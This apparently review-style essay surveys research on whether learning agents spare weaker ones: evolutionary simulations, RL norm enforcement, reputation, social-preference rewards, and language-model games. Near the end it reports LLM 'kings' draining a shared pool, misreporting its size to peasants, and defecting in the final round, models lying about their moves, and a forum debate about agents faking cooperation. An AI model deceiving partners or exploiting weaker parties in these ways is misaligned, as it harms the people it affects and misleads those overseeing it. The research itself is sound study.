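A second model lets witnesses take sides. Rangers attack agents they have seen defect, thugs attack agents they have seen cooperate, and the side with more total strength is more likely to win. When rangers cooperated with everyone, thugs exploited them and took over. When rangers defected against known defectors, they could win in groups of 50 or 100, and in one such run mutual cooperation reached 86%. Even in favourable conditions, rangers took over in only 65% of runs. In groups of 500, they could not remember most defectors, and thugs won every time.

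A ranger shows restraint when it cooperates with a weaker partner it could exploit. Patrzyk and Takáč programmed this rule, but selection decided whether it spread, so a small group can sustain restraint toward agents too weak to defend themselves. The outcome depended on chance differences early in a run. Once either the rangers' or the thugs' alliance could intimidate everyone else, it stayed in power, and the thugs protected exploiters as effectively as the rangers protected cooperators.

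### Learning to enforce a rule

Rangers and thugs inherit their strategies, but in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022), agents had to learn enforcement from scratch, including how to move and aim.

Eight agents from a population of twelve played at a time, gathering berries worth 4 points each. One kind of berry was poisonous. A hundred steps after eating one, an agent began to get only 1 point for each berry it ate. Agents could also fire a beam at each other, in which case the shooter lost 20 points and the target lost 35.

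Köster and colleagues compared three versions of the game. The first had no rules. In the second, when an agent ate a poisonous berry, the others saw it change colour, and a shooter that hit an agent marked this way gained 15 points instead of losing 20. In the third, eating a certain harmless berry left the same mark.

Without rules, agents never learned to avoid the poisonous berries, because the harm came too long after eating. Köster and colleagues also ran two versions with rules, one with only a useful rule and one that added a pointless rule, using 15 populations for each. In both versions, agents first stopped hitting unmarked agents, then got better at hitting marked ones, and only then learned to leave the forbidden berries alone. The pointless rule gave agents more practice at punishing, and for a stretch in the middle of training, groups with both rules earned more than groups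 with only the useful one.

Self-interested learners can therefore become effective enforcers if enforcement is profitable. The designers could instead have marked any agent that took a berry from a weaker neighbour. Taking a 4-point berry would then lose points on average if others punished it more than about 11% of the time, however weak the neighbour was.

The same set-up could just as easily harm the weak. The shooter gets its 15 points whatever the mark is for, and the agents learned to enforce the pointless rule. If sharing a berry with a weak neighbour left a mark, they would presumably learn to punish sharing. The experiment did not test whether punishment would protect or harm the weak, because berries were plentiful, all the agents had the same beam, and an agent that ate the poison harmed only itself.

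In that experiment the designers decided what counted as an offence, but in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), the agents learned this from each other's behaviour. Each agent could see who had hit whom with a punishing beam, and in what situation. It learned from these records to predict what the group disapproved of, and it had a built-in motivation to punish the same things. If an agent could have hit another and did not, the others counted this as approval. Patterns of punishment that arose by chance then spread through the group. In two games, this led to norms that reduced free-riding and raised the agents' rewards.

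Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that real social norms can discriminate against whole classes of people, and this could also happen among agents trained with their method. An unarmed agent cannot register disapproval, because only an agent with a beam can punish. If the armed agents happen not to punish attacks on unarmed ones early in training, the whole group would learn to treat such attacks as acceptable.

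### Reputation without force

Bystanders can also punish by withholding help. In indirect reciprocity, agents help those with a good reputation and refuse those with a bad one. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) derived conditions under which independent learners sustain this behavior. In their game, an agent can give up c so that its partner gains b. Under the simplest norm, called image scoring, helping earns a good reputation and refusing earns a bad one. The next partner sees this reputation with probability q and otherwise assumes it is good.

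An agent that refuses to help saves c now, but with probability q it loses b in the next round. Helping partners in good standing is therefore stable if

dq > c/b.

With b = 3, c = 1 and d = 0.9, partners must see each other's reputations at least 37% of the time. Geng and colleagues also ran simulations in which agents always refused partners in bad standing and had to learn how to treat the rest. The agents started out refusing everyone and learned to help partners in good standing.

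Indirect reciprocity is promising for parties that cannot retaliate, because the agent that went without help plays no part in the punishment. Under image scoring, though, an agent with nothing to give looks the same as one that refuses to give, so it would get a bad reputation and lose the help of others. A norm against taking would suit it better, since an agent that cannot take anything would always be in good standing. This model tests neither case because all its agents have the same abilities.

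Smit and Santos (2024), in *Fairness and Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners through Indirect Reciprocity*, studied a group that was vulnerable because it was small, not because its members were weak. They trained 50 Q-learning agents, 45 in a majority and 5 in a minority. Helping gave the partner a reward of b = 10 and reduced the helper's reward by c = 1. Agents could see which group a partner belonged to. One norm, stern-judging, counts it as good to help an agent in good standing or refuse one in bad standing, and bad to do the opposite. When this norm applied to everyone, agents learned to cooperate and both groups did about equally well. Smit and Santos also tried stern-judging within groups and image scoring between them. Image scoring counts helping as good and refusing as bad, whatever the partner's standing. With this combination, the agents sometimes learned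 to cooperate fairly, but often only the majority received the benefits.

With random pairing, a majority member meets a minority member in about 10% of its encounters, so it loses little if relations with the minority break down. A minority member meets the majority 92% of the time. *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* (2024) reports a similar imbalance, in which the minority cannot sustain cooperation even among its own members if the majority defects, but the majority can manage without the minority's cooperation.

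Stern-judging can also discourage bystanders from helping a weak party. It treats helping an agent in bad standing as bad, so anyone who helps such an agent risks falling into bad standing too. This isolates exploiters, but it would also isolate a weak agent that the group had condemned for some other reason.

Reputation also doesn't restrain an agent that never needs anything from the others. The condition Geng and colleagues derived assumes that an agent able to refuse to help now will want help later.

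### When the strong may later be weak

By the same reasoning, an agent that is strong now may hold back from taking from weaker agents because it expects to be weaker later and wants stronger agents to spare it then. The following model is only an illustration and does not come from a published study.

In each round, an agent is the weaker side with probability w. The stronger side can take something, which gains it g and costs the weaker side l. As long as everyone follows a norm against taking, nobody gains or loses anything. A single violation ends the norm, and from then on the stronger side always takes. An agent can then expect

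(1 − w)g − wl

in each later round. Breaking the norm therefore brings a total of

g + [(1 − w)g − wl]d/(1 − d),

which is zero or less only if

w ≥ g/(d(g + l)).

With g = 1, l = 3 and d = 0.9, an agent has reason to hold back only if it will be the weaker side at least 28% of the time. At d = 0.5, the threshold rises to 50%. An agent that is never the weaker side has no such reason at any value of d, because it gains g in every round once the norm is gone.

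This threat is more credible than direct retaliation by a weak party, because the punisher is the stronger side at that moment and gains by taking. But others have to notice the violations. If they notice only one in ten, the required w rises from 28% to 53%.

The norm is also hard to sustain when taking only moves a resource from one side to the other. In the running example, a stronger agent that takes the other half of an equal split gains 1, and its rival loses 1. At d = 0.9, restraint would then require w to be at least 56%. Since every encounter has one weaker and one stronger side, not everyone can be the weaker side more than half the time. For all agents to have a reason to hold back at this d, victims must lose at least 1.22 times as much as takers gain.

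Having a stronger agent above it doesn't give an agent a reason for restraint if ranks are fixed and everyone knows them. The top agent takes whatever it likes. The second-ranked agent is weaker only than the top agent, which will take from it however it treats those below, so it loses nothing by taking from them. The same reasoning applies to each lower rank in turn.

Ranks therefore have to change soon enough to matter. Suppose an agent is the stronger side half the time, but in long spells. With g = 1, l = 3 and d = 0.9, it has reason to hold back only if the roles switch with a probability of at least 5.6% per round, or about once every 18 rounds. The stronger side must also be the one that expects to become weaker. Young animals have a reason to yield to older ones because they may grow old themselves, as in Grafen's argument about age, but this gives old animals no reason to spare the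 young.

### A proposal to train agents among stronger and weaker ones

In *half baked alignment idea*, an informal proposal on the online forum LessWrong, a writer using the name ozb suggests building this incentive into training. Agents would train among others of widely differing intelligence, so that nearly every agent can expect to meet one much smarter than itself. Food would be plentiful, but agents would need each other's help to get it. ozb hopes that agents would learn to respect less intelligent ones because they want more intelligent ones to respect them. Several weaker agents could also join forces against a stronger one.

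In the comments on the post, ozb adds two features that affect w. An agent might be the smartest for a while, until a smarter one arrives and treats it according to how it treated weaker agents. Agents might also be reincarnated, without knowing how intelligent they will be in their next life. If every level of ability were equally likely, an agent would be the weaker side in about half its encounters, averaged over its lives.

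Reincarnation would affect what an agent learns only if training credited the rewards of later lives to choices made in earlier ones. In most of the experiments described so far, an agent's total reward includes only the rewards from a single episode. If each life were a separate episode, an agent that was strong throughout one life would learn that taking from the weak increases its reward, whatever happened to it in the next life.

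The second post, *More thoughts resulting from my previous post*, proposes the idea as a value that agents should acquire, "never assume you're the smartest/strongest thing you'll ever meet". By the condition above, the mere possibility of meeting something stronger is often not enough, since with l = 3 the chance has to be 28% in every round. If the stronger agent might destroy the weaker one, a much smaller chance is enough, about 1% with l = 100. Even then, the stronger agent would have to know how the other had behaved and treat it accordingly.

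One of the commenters' objections was that conditions change after training. An agent that keeps learning could notice that it does well in its new environment without cooperating with humans. ozb replied that the trained part would serve as a fixed "conscience", setting goals for a larger model that could go on learning. This would stop the agent from unlearning its restraint, but an agent that knew it had no stronger rival would then be holding back out of habit, since it would no longer gain anything by it. The commenters and ozb also discussed whether such a habit would extend to people.

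The same commenter argued that agents could learn to fake cooperation. If agents are rewarded for convincing others that they are cooperative, they would get better at both deceiving and detecting deception. ozb accepted this but replied that genuine altruism is hard to fake, so being somewhat altruistic can be easier than pretending. The commenter later predicted that training would settle into a state with a stable number of rogues, some of whom are never caught. ozb agreed but argued that this could still be better than any other outcome that seemed plausible. The undetected rogues are the main danger to a weak party, and their strength matters more than their number, since one very strong rogue could do more harm than many weak ones.

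It is also unclear who would count as an agent deserving respect. A commenter asked how a trained AI would tell an agent from a rock, whether animals would count, and what would happen once the AI was intelligent enough to see people as ants. ozb answered that, in training, an agent is anything that responds to incentives, can communicate its intentions, and can help or harm you. This definition excludes the parties that most need protection, those that can neither help nor harm a much stronger agent. A party that counted at first could also stop counting as the gap in strength grew.

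The definition could also include too many agents. If agents can vote to remove one that behaves badly, a clever agent could create many simple ones that always vote its way. ozb called this a legitimate point and suggested that agents might not try it because it would not work in the simulation. That safeguard is weak if the tactic works outside the simulation. Another participant proposed giving AIs only as much authority as humans entrust to them. This would block the tactic, but the protection would then come from human control rather than the agents' own incentives.

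A further comment was that a wide range of abilities could let a few agents far ahead of the rest seize power before the others notice, whereas agents of similar strength could keep each other in check. ozb wanted enough agents that each would have a few others near its own level. This would help in the middle of the range, but the most capable agents could still join forces against everyone below them, as the thugs did in Patrzyk and Takáč's simulations.

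### How close experiments have come

No experiment seems to have tested the proposal directly. The simulations by Patrzyk and Takáč have something like reincarnation, because each generation inherits fighting strategies from the last. If strength is not inherited too, a strategy has to succeed in both strong and weak agents. Harassers still won in the first model. A reputation for attacking the weak made others more submissive, while in ozb's proposal it should bring punishment from stronger agents. So inheritance of a strategy by both strong and weak agents does not favour restraint if cruelty improves an agent's reputation.

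Restraint did not emerge either in the version of Foley and colleagues' host-and-visitor model where no agent held the stronger position permanently. The agents learned only a weight for each option, so they could not connect how they were treated when weak with how they acted when strong.

A direct test could use the commons game. The experimenter would give one agent a stronger beam, pass it to another agent at random intervals, and let every agent see how the current holder treated others when it last had the beam. The experimenter would then make handovers rarer, which lowers the holder's chance of being weak soon. If that chance sustains restraint, restraint should break down at some point. A second version would hide the agents' past conduct. If holders still spared the others just as often, the prospect of being weaker later could not explain their restraint.

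## Rewards that count another agent's losses

A self-interested agent has no reason to spare a weaker party that can neither hurt nor help it and that nobody else defends. A designer can protect such a party directly by subtracting its losses from the stronger agent's reward.

An agent trained this way holds back because the designer wrote the other agent's losses into its reward, so its behaviour is not evidence that restraint emerges from self-interest. The behaviour still counts as restraint here if "gain" means points in the game itself. If "gain" meant the modified reward, the agent would gain nothing by taking from the other agent and would merely be indifferent.

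### How large the weight has to be

In the simplest form, an agent's reward is its own points plus k times the other agent's points. If taking something gains the agent g and costs the other l, it changes this total by g − kl. Taking therefore stops being worthwhile when

k > g/l.

With g = 1 and l = 3, k must exceed one third. This condition doesn't depend on p or d, so a large enough k can protect an agent that would lose every fight, even if the stronger agent will never meet it again.

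A modest weight does little to prevent plain transfers, though. If the stronger agent takes the other half of an equal split, it gains exactly what its rival loses, so k must exceed 1 to deter it, which means weighting the rival's losses more heavily than its own gains.

A smaller k is enough to prevent fights. At p = 0.9, attacking a rival that is sure to resist brings the stronger side 0.8 and the weaker side −8.8 on average, while yielding would bring them 0 and 2. Attacking instead of yielding therefore gains the stronger side 0.8 but leaves the rival 10.8 worse off, so an agent with k above 0.074 would yield. An agent with k = 0.1 would yield to a weak rival that resisted but take everything from one that submitted. A small k can therefore prevent fights without giving the weaker side a larger share, unless that side learns that resisting now makes the stronger side yield.

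Group size also affects k. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) describes a common version in which an agent receives a fraction of its own reward plus a fraction of the group's average. If both fractions are one half and the group has twelve members, k for any one victim is only 1/13.

### Penalties for being ahead and for being behind

Early work on such rewards borrowed from the study of human preferences. The economists Fehr and Schmidt had proposed that people dislike unequal outcomes, and Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, turned their model into a reward for learning agents. For two agents it is

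u = own − α · max(other − own, 0) − β · max(own − other, 0),

where α sets the penalty for being behind and β the penalty for being ahead. In larger groups, the penalties are averages over the other agents. Because agents collect apples at different moments, the comparison uses a running total of each agent's rewards that fades over time.

If both agents start level, taking g at a cost of l to the other puts the taker g + l ahead, so it holds back when β > g/(g + l). For a plain transfer this threshold is 0.5, much lower than k > 1. But if the stronger agent starts well behind, taking narrows the gap and is worth g + α(g + l). At α = 5, the value that gave Hughes and colleagues their strongest results, taking 1 from a much richer rival would be worth 11. A weak agent holding good territory would therefore be in more danger from a stronger agent with this reward than from a selfish one.

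Hughes and colleagues saw this kind of spite in a small test. Two agents sat in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other. The poorer agent could press a button that removed the richer one's apples, but it gained nothing by doing so. Selfish agents ignored the button, while agents penalized for being behind pressed it. In similar tests, agents penalized for being ahead gave apples away, even out of their own supply.

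The two penalties helped in different games. In Cleanup, groups of five agents that disliked being ahead found solutions in which two of them kept the river clean. In Harvest, a single agent that disliked being behind could get the whole group to harvest sustainably by fining over-harvesters, but the group lost a large part of its gains to the fines. Hughes and colleagues described agents that dislike being ahead as "quite exploitable", because cooperation required a group made up of them. They also warned that the mix of preferences would need care in games with asymmetric outcomes.

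*Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) uses another idea from psychology, social value orientation, which describes how a person prefers to divide rewards between themselves and others. The paper expresses each division as an angle, the arctangent of the ratio of the others' average reward to the agent's own. An agent loses reward in proportion to the distance between the actual angle and its target. A target of 0° is selfish, 45° means equal shares, and 90° means the others get everything. McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, five of which played at a time. The paper's measure of equality runs from 0 to 1.

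| Population | Harvest: total reward | Harvest: equality | Cleanup: total reward | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All at 0°** | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| **All at 45°** | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| **All at 90°** | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| **Mixed, average 75°** | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Agents that aimed for equal shares did little better than selfish ones, perhaps because shares can be equal even when everyone gets very little. Populations of pure altruists earned far more in total, but most agents worked for the benefit of a few that took the apples. Populations with mixed preferences spread the rewards more evenly. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) continued the work on mixed preferences and noted that researchers still knew little about how such preferences help agents deal with unfamiliar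 partners.

### Why equal outcomes are the wrong target for unequal agents

Both methods treat a difference in reward as a sign that an agent has behaved selfishly. That works if all agents have the same abilities and payoffs. Demir and colleagues show how it can fail when they don't, using a prisoner's dilemma in which one prisoner's earlier conviction adds five years to any sentence. If this prisoner betrays a silent partner, the betrayer serves five years and the partner serves three, so comparing their sentences makes the betrayer look like the victim.

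Agents that earn less for the same work also acquire a motive to harm others. Suppose two agents in Harvest each pick ten apples, worth 0.5 each to one agent and 1.5 each to the other, as in one version that Demir and colleagues built. Their totals are 5 and 15, a gap of 10. With α = 3, the value used in this game, the poorer agent's modified reward is 5 − 3 × 10 = −25. Picking another apple would raise that by 2, but making the other agent miss one would raise it by 4.5.

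The inequity-aversion penalty was so heavy that the low-reward agents stopped moving, and the others collected the remaining apples. When agents were trained with a target of 45°, both types fired equally often, but the high-reward agents spent more time out of play. Demir and colleagues conclude that the low-reward agents were singling them out.

A plain weight k on the other's reward would also have trouble with unequal agents, because the same k could restrain the disadvantaged agent and leave the advantaged one free to take. In Coins, the other game in the study, each of two agents has its own colour of coin, and an agent that takes the other's coin gains points while the owner loses some. In the unequal version, the disadvantaged, low-reward agent gains 0.5 by taking a coin and its rival loses 3, so any k above 0.17 stops it. The high-reward agent gains 1.5 and its rival loses only 1,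 so stopping it requires a k above 1.5.

Demir and colleagues made three changes to the two older methods:

- **Own scale.** Each agent's running total is placed between the lowest and highest values that agent has experienced, and agents compare these positions instead of raw rewards.
- **Individual weights.** Agents with more influence on the environment get a stronger social term. In Harvest with inequity aversion, the multiplier was 6 for agents with a wide beam and 4 for those with an ordinary one.
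- **Local information.** An agent learns how others are doing only from those it can see, which also pass on what they last heard about the rest.

They measured returns in both games and the share of collected coins that matched the agent's own colour. For Harvest they also recorded how late in the episode agents were still collecting rewards, how much time agents spent out of play and how many rivals each one hit. They reported these figures separately for each type of agent, so that one type's losses would be visible even when the overall average was good.

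With the changes, both agents in Coins learned to collect only their own colour under inequity aversion. In Harvest, high-reward and low-reward agents no longer differed in time out of play. The version with unequal beams is more relevant to differences in strength. In that version, ordinary inequity aversion made the group more peaceful than selfish learning did but widened the gap between wide-beam and ordinary agents. The revised method removed the gap and made the group more peaceful. Demir and colleagues tested the changes together, so the contribution of each is unclear, and they set the individual weights by hand.

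Measuring each agent against its own personal best can hide how little the weakest agents have. An agent that others have always kept away from the apples has a low personal best, so it can match that best with very little. If its running total has never exceeded 2 and now stands at 2, it scores 1, the same as an armed agent at a personal best of 20, and the formula would show no inequality between them. The experiments did not test this, since every agent in Harvest could fire.

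### When only one side cares

An agent that gives weight to another's payoff can also be exploited. Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, gave agents an empathy weight λ between 0 and 1. Each agent multiplied its partner's expected payoff by λ and its own by 1 − λ, so k in the earlier condition is λ/(1 − λ). Pairs played 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The agents predicted each other's moves, and some also kept updating a model of their partner's character, including its empathy.

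When both agents had the same weight, they cooperated with each other in about 20% of rounds at λ = 0.3, 53% at 0.4 and 83% at 0.5. The k condition gives roughly the right threshold. Defecting against a cooperator raises the defector's payoff by 2 and lowers the partner's by 3, so cooperation requires k above 2/3, which corresponds to λ above 0.4.

The threshold is lower against a defector. Defecting back raises the agent's payoff by only 1 and lowers the partner's by 4, so the agent cooperates if λ is above 0.2. If an agent with λ = 0.3 knew its partner's move and looked only one round ahead, it would defect against a cooperator and cooperate with a defector.

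Better prediction did not stop exploitation. Paired with a selfish partner, an agent with λ = 0.6 kept cooperating while the partner defected, and it earned about 5 points less per round. In a separate test against a partner that always defected, the empathic agent predicted the defections almost perfectly and cooperated anyway. Selfish agents (λ = 0) almost never cooperated with each other, even when they modelled each other's character. Foresight helped only when the partner responded to the agent's moves. Against tit-for-tat, planning two moves ahead instead of one raised cooperation from 47% to 95% at λ = 0.3.

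Both players in this game are equally strong, so it tests unequal concern, not unequal power. If one player were weaker and more empathic, its concern for the other would add to its losses. Its protection would come from the weight that the stronger player's reward gives to the weaker player's losses.

Albarracin and colleagues suggest letting an agent give less weight to a partner that does not reciprocate. That would protect the empathic agent, but, as with reciprocity, a party with nothing to give could lose the stronger side's concern when it most needed that concern.

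### Whether concern for others can arise without a designer

In all these studies, the designers fixed the weights in advance. An agent that loses 5 points a round to its partner is unlikely to last if training copies the highest earners, so selection would probably remove such weights. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) tested this in Cleanup and Harvest in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*. Each of 50 agents had a small extra network that turned all five players' recent rewards into a bonus or penalty for itself. The agents learned by reinforcement, while an evolutionary process copied and mutated the extra networks of the highest earners.

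When agents met at random, the evolved networks were mostly selfish. In Cleanup, agents with these networks did no better than agents without them, whose total reward was about zero. Two changes made cooperation evolve. In one, the software grouped agents by how cooperative they had recently been, so that cooperators mostly met cooperators. In the other, all five players in a game used the same reward network, and networks spread according to the group's total return. The second change worked even when agents met at random.

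Sharing a reward network in this way is a form of selection between groups. Such selection is seldom strong enough in nature to produce concern for others, but an experimenter can impose it in training. The designer then no longer specifies that concern directly, but still decides what selection favours. Selecting for the group's total reward would not necessarily help its weakest members. McKee and colleagues' altruistic agents earned a high total, but it went to a few of them.

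A designer could select for something other than the total. In *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026) ranked recorded games by how well the group withstood disruptions, then trained a reward function to match the ranking. Their score covers how much each agent eats, how many apples remain, how unequal consumption is and how long agents go without food. It combines these parts with a harmonic mean, which gives extra weight to the lowest. If three parts scored 1 and the fourth 0.25, the result would be 0.57, while an ordinary average would be 0.81. Agents exhausted the apples less often when they received the learned reward in addition to their own.

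Theory also predicts that random meetings favour selfishness. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) describes a theorem by Alger and Weibull about players who give some weight to choosing as they would want everyone to choose. Evolution drives that weight to equal the degree to which players tend to meet their own type, which is zero when they meet at random. In *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023), where players choose their partners, stable populations sort completely by visible labels, and the types that prevail are efficient but parochial. Good treatment that evolves this way may therefore not extend to agents outside the group.

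Selection can also favour restraint between relatives. Hamilton's rule holds that selection favours helping a relative if rb > c, where r is their relatedness, b is the benefit to the relative and c is what the helper gives up. For an animal that gives up g to spare a relative a loss of l, the rule becomes r > g/l, so relatedness takes the place of k.

In *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025), Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé gave 64 Q-learning agents artificial genotypes of six genes and added the partner's payoff to each agent's reward, weighted by the share of genes they had in common. The agents learned to cooperate with partners whose similarity exceeded the threshold that Hamilton's rule predicts. If an agent gave up half as much by cooperating as its partner gained, that would mean at least four shared genes. The researchers wrote the weighting into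 the reward, so the experiment shows that learners follow such a weight, but not that one would arise on its own. The weight was also generous, since two random genotypes match at half their positions on average. *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) likewise uses the rule as a design principle and defines relatedness by the agents' tasks and goals.

In *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution*, concern for a weaker party arose without a reward term for another agent's losses. Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues (2024) simulated up to 2,500 agents that ate plants, reproduced and died, with no reward and no measure of fitness. Each newborn received a slightly mutated copy of its parent's neural network, which stayed fixed for life. An agent could transfer 20 units of its own energy to a neighbour. The giver lost as much energy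 as the neighbour gained, but the same amount can do more for a struggling infant's survival than for an adult's.

Feeding became more common when the researchers made life harder for infants and being fed helped them more. This effect weakened when agents could no longer recognise their own offspring, and weakened further when infants were born at random places instead of beside their parents. Feeding is help rather than restraint, since no agent could take energy from another, but it shows selection favouring a sacrifice for a weaker party. The sacrifice was mainly for kin. Although agents could see which of their neighbours were infants, feeding favoured the feeder's own young more strongly in simulations where there was more of it.

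## What language-model agents do when one holds more power

In the simulation of agents feeding their young, any concern for others came from selection inside the simulation. Language models already have dispositions when they enter a game. They first learn to predict text that people wrote, which is full of examples of fair sharing, broken promises, and good and bad rulers. Developers then tune them to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. If a researcher puts such a model into a game without further training and it spares a weaker player, it is showing a disposition it already had. Only a few studies train language models inside such games, and those bear more directly on whether restraint emerges.

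### Three peasants and a king

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) built a shared-pool game called SovSim for four agents that run on the same language model. The rules come from a laboratory experiment with people. The pool starts at $120, and the game lasts up to 12 rounds. In each round the agents take money in multiples of $3, and whatever remains then doubles, up to a maximum of $120. If less than $12 remains, the pool is permanently gone. Each dollar an agent takes earns it 33 cents, and each dollar left in the pool earns each of the four agents 25 cents. Together the agents can take half the pool every round without shrinking it, which is $15 each when the pool is full.

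There are four versions:

- **Citizens.** All four agents choose at the same time, and each can take up to $30.
- **Boss.** Three workers choose first. The boss sees what they took and then chooses, with the same $30 limit.
- **King.** Three peasants choose first, with the $30 limit. The king can then take any amount of what is left.
- **Misreporting king.** The king first announces the size of the pool, truthfully or not, and the peasants have only this figure to go on.

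The king is in much the same position as the lone armed agent in the commons game, since the peasants cannot stop it. A far-sighted king should still hold back. If the peasants take $12 each, $84 remains. If the king takes all $84, it earns 28 now and nothing afterwards. If it takes $24, the remaining $60 doubles back to $120, and the king earns 23 in every round, or 276 over 12 rounds instead of 28.

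Borah ran each version five times per model. For six of the models, the table gives the percentage of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds. The last column gives the average share of the remaining pool that the king took each round in the ordinary king game.

| Model | Citizens | Boss | King | Misreporting king | King's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 30% |
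| **o3** | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 42% |
| **GPT-5** | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 38% |
| **Llama-3.3-70B** | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40% |
| **GPT-4o-mini** | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 96% |
| **o4-mini** | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90% |

A king's average take can be moderate even when one round's take ruins the pool. Llama's king took about $60 in the first round and nothing afterwards, and the pool still ran out.

A surviving pool doesn't prove that the boss showed restraint either. The GPT-5 boss took about $30 in every round, the most it was allowed. The pool lasted because of that limit and because the workers held back, taking only about $9 each. At those rates, the boss earns about 26 per round and each worker about 19.

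Borah also tested five other models, for a total of eleven. Two of the five, Mistral-Large-3 and Gemma-3-27B, took everything as king in the first round. Gemini-3.1-Flash kept the pool going in all five king games, as GPT-4o did. Compared with the citizens' game, the share of runs that lasted to the end, averaged over all eleven models, fell by 34.5% with a boss, 72.7% with a king and 87.3% with a misreporting king.

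Across the eleven models, the pool collapsed sooner when the boss or king took a larger share (correlation −0.86). Much of this follows from the rules, because a king that leaves less than $12 ends the game at once. The correlation confirms that the boss or king emptied the pool, but it doesn't show why some kings took more than others.

In separate test questions, the six models in the table preferred a sustainable plan to immediate maximum extraction at least 92% of the time, so ignorance of the rules is a poor explanation for how they played. In the game, GPT-4o-mini's king nearly emptied the pool in the first round, and its agents earned about $10 each, compared with $258 each as citizens. This hurt the king as well as the peasants, so it looks more like short-sightedness than calculated exploitation.

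The words "king" and "peasant" do not seem to cause this behavior either. When Borah tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini with neutral names instead, both models behaved much as before.

When the king could misreport the pool, the six models in the table announced a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds. The prompt had told them the figure did not need to be true, so this is weak evidence of a tendency to lie unprompted. Most of the models understated the pool, which leads peasants to take less and leave more for the king. The pool did not collapse detectably sooner than in the ordinary king game, but earnings were less equal.

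### Holding back until the last round

In one king game that lasted to the end, GPT-4o, playing the king, took about $15 to $20 in each of the first eleven rounds and about $75 in the last. In an o3 run that also lasted to the end, the king took little early and a large share at the end.

GPT-4o's written reasoning changed at the same point. In round 11, it justified a small take by the need to keep the pool full. In round 12, its reasoning began, "This is the final month, so there is no need to consider sustainability". By the payoff rule, taking $75 instead of $15 earned the king 5 more and cost the three peasants a total of 45. A king would have taken nothing if it had given the peasants' losses just over a ninth of the weight it gave its own gains.

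The king's earlier restraint was like the herder's, which lasts only while taking less now brings more later. Two human annotators classed 90% of a sample of this king's reasoning as prosocial. But much of that reasoning was about keeping the pool full, which also benefited the king, so the label is poor evidence of concern for the peasants.

Gemini's king was the most restrained. It took more than an equal share in only one round in twelve, although its peasants did so in every round. Moving first may have helped the peasants, because when they take a little more than their share, a patient king must either take less or ruin the pool.

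Borah compared the kings with 19 people who had played king in the original experiment. The people played only once, so they had no later rounds to consider, and GPT-4o's last round is the better match. In that round, its king took about four times the human average of $18.16. GPT-4o's kings took a similar amount to the people, $17.40, in the first round, when they still had later rounds to consider. A one-round version for language models would be a cleaner test of whether they spare peasants for any reason other than later gain.

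### A lone agent that believes what others announce

A model can also lose out to others that have no extra powers under the rules. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced a move to the others and then chose its actual move. The researchers prompted each agent to maximise its own outcome.

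The largest gaps appeared in the Diner's Dilemma, in which five diners split a bill equally and each orders a cheap or an expensive meal. Whatever the others do, ordering the expensive meal raises a diner's own payoff by 3.8 and lowers each of the other four's by 1.2. Everyone gets 3 if all order the cheap meal and 2 if all order the expensive one.

| One agent | Four others | The one earns | Each of the four earns |
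|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-4-Maverick** | GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| **Llama-4-Maverick** | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.02 | 2.62 |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | GPT-5.2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Shi and colleagues attribute the gaps to how the models treat announcements. Llama tended to order the cheap option when the others announced that they would, treating the announcements as commitments. GPT and Claude ordered the expensive option whatever Llama announced. The payoffs fit this account closely. If the other four always ordered the expensive option, Llama must have ordered the cheap one in about 31% of rounds with GPT and 52% with Claude. Llama lost more when it announced last, after hearing everyone else.

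Llama had as many options as the other four agents, so it was not weaker in that sense. It could have ordered the expensive meal every time and earned 2, like the rest. The others did not need to single it out, since the expensive meal was their best order against anyone. But they did not give up any of their own gain in response to a cooperative partner.

Claude and GPT ended up level because neither yielded. At first, both usually said they would order the cheap option and then ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round they were truthfully announcing the expensive order, and their ratings of each other's trustworthiness had risen from about 1.3 to 4 on a five-point scale, although they treated each other no better.

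The gaps depended heavily on the game, reaching 0.45 in one about contributing to a shared fund and staying below 0.40 in three others. Exploitation was severe only where one agent's cooperation directly benefited the agents that did not cooperate.

### Threats and a reputation for restraint

Animal contests often stay peaceful because the weaker side gives way. Language models gave way much less readily in the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides simultaneously announced an intention and chose an action, with options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

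Threats seldom worked. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which included alerts and threats as well as strikes, and after 18% of those that reached the use of tactical nuclear weapons. Eight of the available options were concessions of some kind, but no model ever chose one, even when it was losing badly.

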